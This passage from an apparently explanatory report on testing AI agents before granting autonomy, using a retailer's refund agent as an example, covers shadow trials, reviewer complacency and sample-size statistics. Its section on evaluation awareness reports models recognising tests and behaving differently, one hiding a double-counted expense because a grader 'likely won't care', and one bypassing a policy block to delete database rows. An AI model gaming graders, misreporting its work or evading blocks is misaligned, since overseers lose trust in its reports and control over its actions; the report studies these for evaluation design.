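The ontology's lead over personas in coverage (48.3% against 33.1%) was statistically significant and recurred when two other AI models wrote the scenarios. Its leads over the other two conditions were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so giving the writer relevant extracts may work about as well as giving it the full structure. Tuan and Sanyal found no significant differences in fault detection, and the ontology's low figure in the last column did not recur with the other two models.

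The researchers did not compare test results with later incidents, so the study doesn't show that an agent that passes such tests will fail less often in use. Even in the best condition, the tests covered only half of the requirements, while the researchers' framework calls for 95%. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the main set of scenarios and judged all of them. One author designed both the ontology and the checklist, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. The retailer can still use the method on a small scale by counting the clauses of its refund policy that the scenarios test. It should also plant faults in a copy of the agent to see whether the scenarios expose them, since wide coverage did not improve detection in this study.

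### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the agent receives live requests and records what it would do, while employees make the decisions. Medical researchers call this a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as testing a model in its intended setting, on new cases, without affecting patient care or the institution's operations. The retailer would hide the agent's proposals from the employees so the proposals couldn't influence the decisions used to check them.

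Live cases reflect the actual mix of requests, including conditions that past data may not capture, as *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out. They also test the connections between the agent and the company's systems. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) lists problems that shadow operation reveals, including missing data, fragile integrations, needless escalations and corrections that employees make unnoticed. At a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent in shadow operation to screen new customers. It missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A simulated test then identified the rule, so shadow operation and simulation can complement each other.

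Shadow operation never shows the consequences of the agent's own actions. If the agent would have refused a claim that an employee paid, the retailer doesn't learn whether the customer would have complained, found the missing receipt or gone elsewhere. If the agent would have asked a question, it isn't sent, and the real conversation continues without it. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial can measure accuracy, speed and technical reliability on incoming cases but cannot directly show that pathologists' workload falls. The retailer would learn how often the agent's first decisions fail, but not whether a failure really costs $150.

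When an agent's proposal differs from an employee's decision, the agent isn't always wrong. In *The silent trial*, about an AI tool for kidney ultrasounds, researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery. They acknowledge that the decision to operate depends on patients' preferences and the surgeon's judgement as well as on the disease. The retailer needs an adjudicator to settle each disagreement by the written criteria. The adjudicator should also check a random sample of agreements, because the agent and the employee may have overlooked the same exception in the refund policy.

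The retailer already pays people to handle these requests, but deciding a case from scratch takes longer than checking a proposal. If deciding costs $5 and checking costs $3, hiding the agent's proposals on 500 randomly chosen requests a week adds $1,000 to the weekly cost. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes an arrangement in which auditors see the agent's answers and still review every case. Their decisions provide correct answers for testing at no extra cost, but are no longer independent of the agent's.

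Shadow operation also takes time and resources. An executive at Wingify, a software company, told Financial Express that a capability can take weeks to reach this stage and another quarter or two to be granted limited autonomy, and that some never are. *The silent trial* adds that the organisation hosting the trial needs enough cases to finish it within a reasonable time, people who can assess the model, and somewhere to store the data.

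Medicine has no agreed standard for silent trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that their terminology and reporting vary widely and that there is no formal guidance. Associate Professor McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidance, says in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that she would like silent trials to become mandatory. Until a standard exists, a vendor's statement that its agent "ran in shadow mode" is weak evidence unless the vendor also explains how it chose the cases, who saw the proposals and who judged them.

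### Supervised use

In supervised use, the agent's proposals take effect once a person approves them, which is how the retailer works today. The retailer can see how customers respond to the agent's decisions, and it gets a record of corrections as part of normal work. It can't see what effects the proposals that employees block would have had.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that went through this stage before automating. It first recorded how its operators worked, typically for a week or at least one business cycle. An agent trained on those records then proposed actions, and operators approved or corrected the ones that affected customers, such as sending a message. The system later acted alone, but only where a second model rated the action as likely to be correct.

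Operators accepted 91.7% of the agent's proposals to transfer a chat but only 50.81% of its proposed messages. These figures don't translate directly into failure rates, because Borovkov and colleagues estimated that 37.2% of the 9,370 rejections they analysed came from operators' preferences or optional steps. If the retailer's employees correct 3% of proposals and a third of those corrections reflect only their preferences, the corrections suggest a failure rate of 2%. Employees should give a reason for each correction, and an adjudicator should check whether the original proposal broke the written criteria.

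Continuing to require approval takes operator time and money. When Borovkov and colleagues' system stopped requiring an operator to confirm the end of every session, operator time per customer fell from about 188 seconds to 150, with no significant change in how correctly cases were resolved. At the retailer, approval costs $6,000 a week, and another month of supervised testing would delay any saving by a month.

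### Reviewers who stop checking

Although corrections based on an employee's preferences make an agent look worse than it is, an inattentive employee can make it look better by missing its failures. Suppose the agent fails on 2% of requests and an employee catches 70% of those failures. The correction rate is then 0.02 × 0.7, or 1.4%, which is above the retailer's 1% limit. If the employee caught only 45%, the rate would be 0.9%, and the same agent would appear to meet the limit. A low correction rate may therefore mean a good agent or an inattentive reviewer, and the retailer can't tell which from the approval records alone.

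Researchers call this kind of inattention automation complacency. A reliable agent makes it more likely, because a reviewer who finds one failure in 200 cases gets little reward for reading the other 199 carefully. Too many alerts can also lead people to disregard a valid one, according to a guide to testing AI agents published by Mondaq, a legal news service. The guide distinguishes theoretical oversight, in which a person could stop the agent, from practical oversight, in which the person also has a real chance of knowing when to do so. The problem affects much of the evidence organisations use, since 74% of the teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* relied mainly on human evaluation.

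A correction rate can also fall because reviewers become complacent. In *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), an agent may gain authority over a skill if its correction rate is below a ceiling and lower than it was three test periods earlier, and a person authorises the change. An agent with a constant 2% failure rate could meet both numerical conditions if its reviewer's catch rate fell from 90% to 45%, because the correction rate would drop from 1.8% to 0.9%. Weber and Taneja recognise this weakness and recommend monitoring reviewers and periodically testing them with planted errors.

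If the retailer plants 40 errors in the approval queue and its employees catch 28, the estimated catch rate is 70%. With so few errors the estimate is rough, and the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 82%.

The retailer can then correct what it reads from the approval records. If r is the share of cases in which employees catch a real failure and d is their catch rate, the estimated failure rate is

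q = r/d.

With r = 1.4% and d = 70%, q is 2%. The two ends of the interval for d give a range for q of about 1.7% to 2.6%, ignoring chance variation in r. The whole range is above 1%, so the retailer can reject the agent without knowing the catch rate precisely. If r were 0.7%, the range would be about 0.9% to 1.3%, which includes 1%, so the retailer would need to plant more errors or find another source of evidence.

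Crude planted errors, such as a $200 refund on a $20 order, are easier to notice than the agent's real failures, so a correction based on them will overstate how well reviewers catch those failures. The retailer should take most of the planted errors from failures that adjudicators found in replay or shadow operation. It should also plant only a few at a time, because forty in one week would be 2% of the queue and might make employees more alert than usual. Ten a week for four weeks would be harder to notice. The payment system has to block every planted proposal, even if an employee approves it, so that a missed error doesn't become a real payment.

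The retailer also has to measure how often reviewers reject correct proposals, because an employee who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors. It should tell employees that some cases are tests, since secret testing could damage trust, but not which ones. Each employee's results will be too uncertain to use for ranking, but they may reveal someone who approves nearly everything within a few seconds.

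A second reviewer can help estimate how many failures the first misses, without planted errors. Suppose two employees independently examine the same cases, and the first finds 28 failures, the second finds 30, and 21 are on both lists. The first employee caught 21 of the second's 30, a catch rate of about 70%, so the total number of failures is about 28/0.7, or 40. This assumes that the two miss failures independently, so the estimate is too low when some failures are hard for everyone to see. The organisation can deliberately include such hard cases among planted errors, so the two methods work well together.

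If employees caught 70% of failures, the break-even rate would rise to about 2.9%, but that would not justify relaxing the 1% limit. It would be better for the retailer to find out why employees miss the other 30%.

### Choosing the cases

Every method except simulation uses real requests, and how the retailer chooses them can bias the result. Employees asked to supply "typical" cases tend to leave out the confusing ones. Selecting requests at random as they arrive avoids this, provided the sample also includes requests that customers later abandoned and those staff passed to a manager. The sample should also cover a full business cycle, because January's gift returns may differ from October's requests. For their offline test, Stoianov and colleagues drew 500 conversations at random, but only from those an earlier program had failed to handle. They point out that the set does not represent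 all of the company's traffic.

A simple random sample contains few examples of rare requests. If disputes over an item's condition make up 10% of the retailer's requests, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 100 of them. The retailer can instead test 500 disputes and 500 simple requests, choosing at random within each group.

| Type of request | Share of live requests | Cases tested | Failures | Failure rate |
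|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90% | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Disputed | 10% | 500 | 20 | 4% |

The agent failed on 21 of the 1,000 cases, or 2.1%, but disputes are far more common in the test than in live traffic. To estimate the live rate, the retailer weights each group by its real share:

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.58%.

Without this reweighting, the retailer would reject an agent whose estimated failure rate is below its 1% limit. The same approach works for costly requests, such as those close to the $200 ceiling.

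Reweighting makes some failures count for much more than others. One more failure among the simple requests would raise the estimate by 0.18 percentage points, but one more among the disputes would raise it by only 0.02. The retailer therefore can't cut the number of simple cases too far. It also needs to know each group's share of live traffic. Difficult cases that employees invent have no share of live traffic, so they should be tested separately and left out of the estimate.

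The retailer will probably adjust the agent's instructions during testing, and each adjustment makes the cases already used less informative. Suppose it tries 20 versions on the same 500 requests, and every version has a true failure rate of 1.5%. If chance affected each version independently, there would be about a 70% probability that at least one showed three failures or fewer, an apparent rate of 0.6% or less. The retailer might then choose that version even though it only looked better by luck. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be optimistic because they repeatedly used the same offline test to choose between versions.

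The remedy is to keep a final set of cases that nobody uses while tuning the agent. *READY or Not* chooses the rules for human review on one set of cases, freezes them, and tests them on another. Jiang and colleagues likewise take the failures they use for training and the cases for evaluation from separate sources. If the agent fails the final test and the retailer adjusts it in response, the next test needs new cases, because the old ones have now been used for tuning. The retailer gets 2,000 requests a week, so it can replace them quickly. A small shop may have only one usable final set in a year, so it should wait until the agent is ready before using it.

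### Harm caused by the test itself

Testing an AI system can cause the damage the test was meant to prevent. In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories reached real outside systems during misconfigured evaluations. This happened to laboratories with specialist staff, so an ordinary company shouldn't assume its test environment is sealed just because someone intended it to be.

The retailer should decide what the agent can access before deciding what to ask it to do. The guide published by Mondaq advises defining the data, tools, credentials and external systems an agent may use in a trial, then testing whether the system as configured enforces those limits. An instruction not to pay customers is a weak control if the agent holds a working payment credential. For replay and simulation, the retailer can use invented accounts, a payment service that moves no money and a network that blocks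 outside connections. Someone should try to bypass each limit before the first run.

Shadow operation needs similar care because the agent works with live records. It should have permission to read only the records each case requires and no permission to change them. The retailer also has to check that lookups have no side effects, since opening a claim in some systems might automatically email the customer. In supervised use, where real payments are possible, the payment system itself should refuse any refund that lacks an employee's approval. During all these tests, someone should watch the logs and be able to cut off the agent's access immediately.

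## Systems that may behave differently when tested

Replay, simulation, shadow operation and supervised use all assume that the agent's behaviour under test and in use comes from the same distribution. For the retailer, the test has to contain the same mix of requests as an ordinary week, and the agent has to be as likely to approve a given request during the test as in later use. If either condition does not hold, the retailer can measure the failure rate precisely in testing and still be wrong about the rate in use.

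The mix of requests is the easier condition to check. Random sampling and reweighting correct most differences between the requests in testing and those in deployment, but customers may send different claims once they learn how the agent decides.

A harder problem arises if the agent recognises a test and acts differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The term need only mean that something in the model's processing distinguishes a test from real work, not that the model has anything like human awareness.

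The assumption can also fail, even if the agent never detects that it is being tested, because people have selected or tuned the agent until it passes the evaluator's checks. Suppose the agent fails on 3% of requests and the evaluator detects two-thirds of those failures. If the retailer adjusts the agent until the evaluator finds no failures, the measured rate falls from 2% to zero, but the real rate may still be 1%.

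Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a related case in an expense-auditing task. Two rules applied to one receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its written reasoning, the model planned to include both and mention the overlap. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into short phrases produced "the grader likely won't care", although the task had not mentioned a grader. The model's final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its environment.

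### Evidence that models recognise tests

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, through a stage of training that rewarded success at tasks and came before any safety training. In tests of whether the model would misbehave, the share of runs in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In tests of engineering skill, that share stayed at zero.

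Models can recognise tests much more often when researchers ask them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models told them apart with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues treat such figures as an upper bound on what models would notice without being asked. The real transcripts came from public sources, and the style of the model that wrote a transcript affected whether other models took it for a test.

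The AISI results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 show the same difference between what a model mentions and what it can detect. AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research assistant. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs, and in 2.8% of runs that continued work already under way. AISI attributes these low rates mainly to its more realistic test environments. But when AISI showed the model real usage data beside a synthetic copy and asked which was real, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing.

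Realistic tests can therefore become less convincing as models improve. In an earlier study of Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, AISI built simulations that neither model could reliably tell from real usage. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that each generation of its models recognises tests more easily. The clues include synthetic data, inconsistent responses from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular action. A model can detect even a simulation built from real conversations if a simulated tool gives an implausible answer, for example if the order system in the retailer's replay reports a delivery date before the purchase date.

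### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test and still do what it would have done anyway. To find out whether recognition affects its behaviour, researchers have to compare how it behaves in tests and in use, or alter what it treats as a test and see whether its actions change.

According to Infobae, in November 2026 Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI took six models' results on a test of whether an agent respects warnings and compared them with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

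The probable reason is that many runs misjudged what the test measured. The model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, and six models is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that recognising a test always makes a system look better than it is.

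Other experiments have found the effect that sceptics fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat. The model took a forbidden or unintended shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. The experiment also measures the effect of telling a model that it is being tested, which may differ from the effect of the model recognising a test on its own.

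The effect of being told about monitoring also varies between models. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes a study by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues of ten mostly older or smaller models. The models faced everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. When told that someone might monitor their answers, they followed the rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often, depending on the model.

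Researchers can also intervene inside a model. Ivanov quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports that misbehaviour increased moderately when Anthropic suppressed a signal that distinguished tests from ordinary conversation. The increase was mainly in cooperation with harmful instructions, and random changes had much smaller effects. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's alternative explanation that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, the model would also do this with real users, and suppressing the signal would make it look worse than it is.

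Against these results, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and a 2026 study in which models' expressed awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Unexpressed awareness may matter more. Anthropic used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity and judged that recognition of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no indication of how much this affected behaviour, or whether the effect was for better or worse.

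The retailer can't adjust its test result by a standard amount to account for the system recognising that it is being tested, because the effect of recognition has been large in some models, negligible in others, and sometimes in the opposite direction.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can accept that the evidence is mixed and still object to relying on tests. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent behaves well only when it thinks it is being observed, and a 90% chance that it behaves equally well all the time. If the first kind of agent can recognise every test, both kinds will produce the same results, so the probability will stay at 10% however many tests the agent passes.

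The conclusion follows from the premises, so any weakness must be in the premises. One of them is that the agent recognises every test, which is unlikely. But the sceptic doesn't need perfect recognition. Let s be the share of test cases that the agent treats as tests, u the share of live cases that it mistakes for tests, and f its failure rate on cases that it treats as real. If it never fails on cases that it treats as tests, then

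failure rate in the test = (1 − s)f

failure rate in use = (1 − u)f.

The failure rate in use is therefore (1 − u)/(1 − s) times the measured rate. If the retailer measures 0.5% and the agent mistakes 10% of live requests for tests, the rate in use is 0.45%/(1 − s), which rises steeply as s approaches 1.

| Share of test cases recognised | Failure rate in the test | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
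| 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 2.25% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 9% |

More test cases would make the 0.5% figure more precise but wouldn't show which row applies. The top row shows that an agent's suspicion that it is being tested is not a problem in itself. An agent that suspects a test equally often in live requests and test cases behaves the same in both, so the retailer needs to worry only if the agent can tell them apart.

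Another premise is that the agent never fails when it treats a case as a test. This can hold only for failures that the agent could have avoided. An agent that misunderstands the refund policy will apply it wrongly, and one without access to the warehouse's records can't look up a missing parcel, whether or not it recognises a test. Clean cases are therefore still good evidence that the agent can do the work, but weaker evidence that it will always make the effort, for example by checking the return record when a plausible story would let it skip that step.

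The argument also depends on the system behaving worse when it treats a case as unobserved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how this could happen. If training rewards good behaviour that depends on the model believing it is monitored, the model may misbehave in use when it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that nobody is watching. Their experiments suggest that incentives matter. In one test, signs of evaluation awareness increased over the course of training when they told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its release, but not when they told it that scoring below the threshold would. An agent handling a refund request has no comparable stake in the outcome, so the behaviour the sceptic describes is less likely there, though still possible.

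The measured effects also fall short of the pattern that the argument describes. Fable 5.2 still took shortcuts in 7% of runs when it was told in the prompt that the task was a benchmark, and OpenAI's six models did better in real use than in the test. Test results can't exclude a conditional agent, but that isn't evidence that such agents are common. How much an organisation should worry about one depends on what else it can find out and on what the agent could do if the sceptic is right.

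### Evidence from cases that don't look like tests

One response is to collect evidence from live traffic that is no different from ordinary use. In shadow operation the requests are real, so their content can't reveal a test. The tools might still reveal one, for example if the payment service never confirms a payment. OpenAI recommends that evaluations match real use in the kind and length of work. It found that improving a model on tests built from observed failures also made it behave more safely in use.

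Supervised use is closer still to autonomous use, but an employee approves each action, and the retailer proposes to remove that approval. An agent that behaves well because a person will check its proposals may behave differently once the checks stop. The retailer can reduce this problem by keeping the agent's instructions and tool responses the same before and after the change, and by never mentioning whether anyone reviews its work. Even then, the retailer can't be sure that it has removed every clue about whether the agent is supervised.

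After the grant, employees can audit cases that the retailer draws at random once the agent has acted. The agent can't treat these cases differently, because nobody has chosen them when it acts. They are therefore a fair sample of everything the agent did, even if it always behaves as though someone might be watching. This answers the sceptic better than any test before the grant. But an audit finds a failure only after it has happened, and may miss one that occurs in one case in 100,000. It also requires an evaluator that can detect the failure, and records that the agent can't alter.

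### Evidence from inside the model

Developers can look in a system's written reasoning or internal activity for signs that it behaves differently when tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. If that worked reliably on ordinary models, a developer could test a system with its ability to recognise tests switched off.

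Written reasoning is easier to obtain but less dependable, as the missing remarks about a grader in the expense audit show. In one scenario that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the model had an incentive to falsify a log. Between an intermediate stage of training and release, the share of runs in which it wrote about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing it down. They also warn that training a model directly against such reasoning may teach it to avoid detection.

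*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical method could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of all six models it studied. This shows that the models contain information that distinguishes the two, but not that they use it to decide what to do. A retailer that rents a commercial model usually can't examine its internals, so it has to rely on whatever the developer publishes.

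### Limits that don't depend on the agent's intentions

If the payment system itself enforces the $200 ceiling and the cap on total payments, these limits hold even if the agent is careless or behaved well only during testing.

An instruction limits an agent only if the agent follows it. In one of Anthropic's simulated audits, Claude Opus 5 received a reminder that any deletion needed the user's confirmation in the current turn. It treated an earlier request to clean up the batch as sufficient and deleted 120 jobs. In another task, a policy block stopped it from deleting rows in a database, and it used a workaround without asking. A limit therefore has to be in a system that the agent can't change. If a test of such a limit on payments covers every way the agent could send one, the result is reliable even if the agent behaves differently when tested, because it depends on the payment system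 and not on the agent's disposition.

Even with these limits, the agent could refuse valid claims or pay invalid ones below the ceiling, so the retailer also needs audits.

### When the objection is decisive

Suppose the retailer's agent fails 0.5% of the time in tests but on 10% of live requests. It would make 200 wrong decisions a week, which would cost the retailer $30,000 while saving it $6,000 in reviews. But if employees checked 200 randomly chosen cases in the first week, they would find about 20 failures on average, compared with two for an agent at the 1% limit. The retailer could then restore human approval after a loss it can afford. The sceptical argument is a reason to audit heavily at first and to enforce the ceiling and cap, but not to refuse the grant.

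The objection is decisive when a single failure could cause serious, irreversible harm and the only evidence against that failure is the agent's good behaviour in tests. For example, an agent might be able to delete all the retailer's customer records and their backups. Ten thousand harmless deletions in tests would be weak evidence that it would not do so in live use, and a later audit could only confirm the loss. The objection is also decisive when an agent controls the logs or access rules its auditors rely on, because its misconduct could corrupt the evidence from live use as well.

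Evaluators of advanced models already face this difficulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. AISI says it can't be confident that Claude Opus 5's good results represent how the model behaves in use.

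Many grants of autonomy are riskier than small refunds but safer than irreversible deletions, and an organisation can often reduce the risk by delaying the agent's actions. If the retailer wanted to let the agent decide refunds of $2,000, it could hold each payment for two days while employees checked a random sample and every unusually large batch. Employees would then see a sudden rise in failures before most of the money had left the account.

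## How many cases are needed

An agent can pass a test by luck. An agent that fails on 5% of requests will handle ten in a row correctly about 60% of the time. The retailer therefore has to decide how many cases to test before treating a good result as evidence that its agent fails on fewer than 1% of requests. The calculations below assume that every verdict is correct, that the test cases are a random sample of the requests the agent will handle, and that the agent behaves the same way in testing and in use.

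### The number of clean cases

If an agent fails on a share p of requests, and no outcome depends on another, its chance of handling n requests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For an agent with p = 1%, that chance falls to 5% when

(1 − 0.01)^n = 0.05,

which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1. The retailer therefore needs 299 requests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

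For small p, n is roughly 3/p, because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. After n clean cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore roughly 3/n. A limit of 0.1% would require 2,995 clean cases, or about a week and a half of the retailer's requests.

The retailer can also plan a test that allows one failure. It then has to add the chance of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)^(n−1), to the left side of the equation, and the number of cases needed rises to 473. Allowing two failures raises it to 628. The retailer has to choose the test before running it, because adding cases after an unwelcome result gives a bad agent extra chances to pass.

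Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a result this good would occur at most 5% of the time if the failure rate were above the limit. It is not the probability that the agent meets the limit, which also depends on what share of the candidate agents do. If 100 of 1,000 candidates fail on 0.2% of requests and the other 900 fail on just over 1%, about 55 of the better agents and 45 of the others would pass the 299-case test. Nearly half of the agents that passed would therefore be over the limit.

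The mathematics does not require a 95% confidence level. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study of self-driving cars, notes that the automotive industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. The retailer would need 69 clean cases at 50% and 459 at 99%. The 95% level is already cautious for refunds because the retailer loses money only if the failure rate exceeds 2%, and an agent with a 2% failure rate would pass the 299-case test only about once in 400 attempts.

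These figures apply to a simple random sample. The earlier test used 500 simple and 500 disputed requests, but simple requests make up 90% of live traffic, so even 1,000 clean results would have been equivalent to only about 556 random cases (500/0.9). The test gave an estimated live failure rate of 0.58%, with a 95% upper bound of about 1.3%. The bound is that high mainly because one failure in 500 simple requests is compatible with a true rate of 0.9% among them. With a bound that high, the retailer hasn't yet shown that the agent is good enough, although it may be.

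### Good agents that fail the test

A good agent can also fail a test through bad luck. The table gives the chance that agents with different true failure rates pass each of the three tests for a 1% limit.

| True failure rate | No failures in 299 cases | At most one in 473 | At most two in 628 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

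All three tests are equally strict with an agent whose failure rate is at the limit, but the shortest rejects almost half of agents whose failure rate is a fifth of the limit. Such an agent, with a 0.2% failure rate, would make about four wrong decisions a week, costing $600, and save $6,000 in reviews, so each week without it costs the retailer $5,400. If an adjudicator's verdict costs $5, testing 628 cases instead of 299 adds about $1,650.

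Even 628 cases are too few for an agent at 0.5%. The retailer could instead test a whole week's 2,000 requests and allow up to 12 failures. An agent at 1% would still pass less than 5% of the time, while one at 0.5% would pass about 79% of the time. Adjudication would cost $10,000, which the agent would recover in a little over two weeks. A shop with 20 requests a week can't do this, since it would need 15 weeks just to collect 299 cases.

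The closer an acceptable agent is to the limit, the more cases are needed to avoid wrongly rejecting it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take about 5 billion test miles to show that self-driving cars kill 20% fewer people per mile than human drivers do. But cars that really were 20% safer would have only an even chance of passing that test. Raising the chance to 80% would take more than 11 billion miles.

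### Cases that fail together

A customer who writes unclear messages may confuse the agent every time. The retailer therefore learns less from ten requests by that customer than from ten requests by ten different customers, and the formula (1 − p)^n overstates the evidence when many requests come from the same customer.

Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one failure says nothing about the customer's other requests, and 1 if all of a customer's requests succeed or fail together. For n cases in groups of m, the effective number of independent cases is roughly

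n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose the retailer tests 300 requests, ten from each of 30 customers, and ρ is 0.2. The 300 cases count as 300/2.8, or about 107, independent cases. If all 300 are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.8%, compared with 1% for 300 independent cases. More requests from the same 30 customers would help very little, because by this formula the total can never exceed 30/0.2, or 150, independent cases.

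The formula is approximate because it describes the uncertainty of an average, and the exact bound depends on how failures cluster. If each customer has their own failure rate, and those rates follow a beta distribution (a standard curve for unknown proportions) with the same correlation, the bound is about 1.8%. Under both calculations, the retailer has not shown that the failure rate is below 1%.

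A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, but the retailer can check whether failures from development or supervised use came from the same few customers. Drawing one request from each of 299 customers is simpler, but requests can be linked in other ways. A hundred customers may complain about one faulty batch of shoes, or a slow warehouse database may spoil every decision made in the same hour. Spreading the test over several weeks and many products reduces both problems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models consecutive failures with two unknown probabilities, one that any given run fails and one that a run fails when the previous run did.

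### Repeated runs of the same request

Running one request several times also produces linked cases. If the correlation between runs of the same request is 0.5, five runs of each of 100 requests count as about 167 independent cases, while one run of each of 500 requests counts as 500. A retailer that wants to know the agent's average failure rate should therefore test new requests rather than repeat old ones. Repeated runs help show whether the agent fails on the same requests each time or on different ones.

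Researchers summarise repeated runs in two ways. The measure pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds on all k. If its success rate on the task is s and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

pass^k = s^k.

An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task will succeed at least once in three attempts 97% of the time, but on all three only 34% of the time. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, present these figures as an example from empirical testing, though they are exactly what the arithmetic gives. They argue that reporting pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, encourages companies to deploy fragile agents. Real agents succeed more often on some tasks than others, which narrows the gap between the two measures. An agent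 that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and never on the rest scores 70% on both.

The right measure depends on whether customers can resubmit a request. When the retailer's agent decides each request once, the average failure rate determines the cost. But a dishonest customer may submit the same false claim three times and need only one of them to be paid. If the agent wrongly pays that claim 30% of the time, the customer will succeed at least once 66% of the time. The retailer can prevent this by sending repeat claims to a person.

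Success rates on repeated runs are only part of what makes an agent reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues define twelve measures under four headings: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety. Besides the customer-service simulation τ-bench, they used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires an assistant to browse the web and work with files. In addition to the five identical runs, they

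- reworded each task's instructions in five ways;
- made tools fail with a probability of 20%;
- changed the names and formats that the tools used;
- asked the agent after each task how confident it was of having succeeded.

They scored robustness as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, up to a maximum of 1.

The small gains in overall reliability came mostly on τ-bench, with barely any on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools and altered formats well, but many remained sensitive to the wording of instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing failed tasks from completed ones. The most common violations on τ-bench were incorrect charge and refund amounts.

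Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent's capability makes separate measures of reliability redundant only when its accuracy is near perfect. Below that, an agent that always fails on the same identifiable tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at the same rate unpredictably, because the retailer could send those tasks to a person.

The study used only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each. Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0 for consistency, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because chance often produces an uneven split. The researchers found low scores, and even these are, if anything, too high. The study was designed to compare models and cannot show that a model meets a limit like the retailer's. τ-bench supplied 26 tasks, and even a perfect record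 on 26 independent cases would show only that the failure rate is below about 11%.

### Adding evidence from elsewhere

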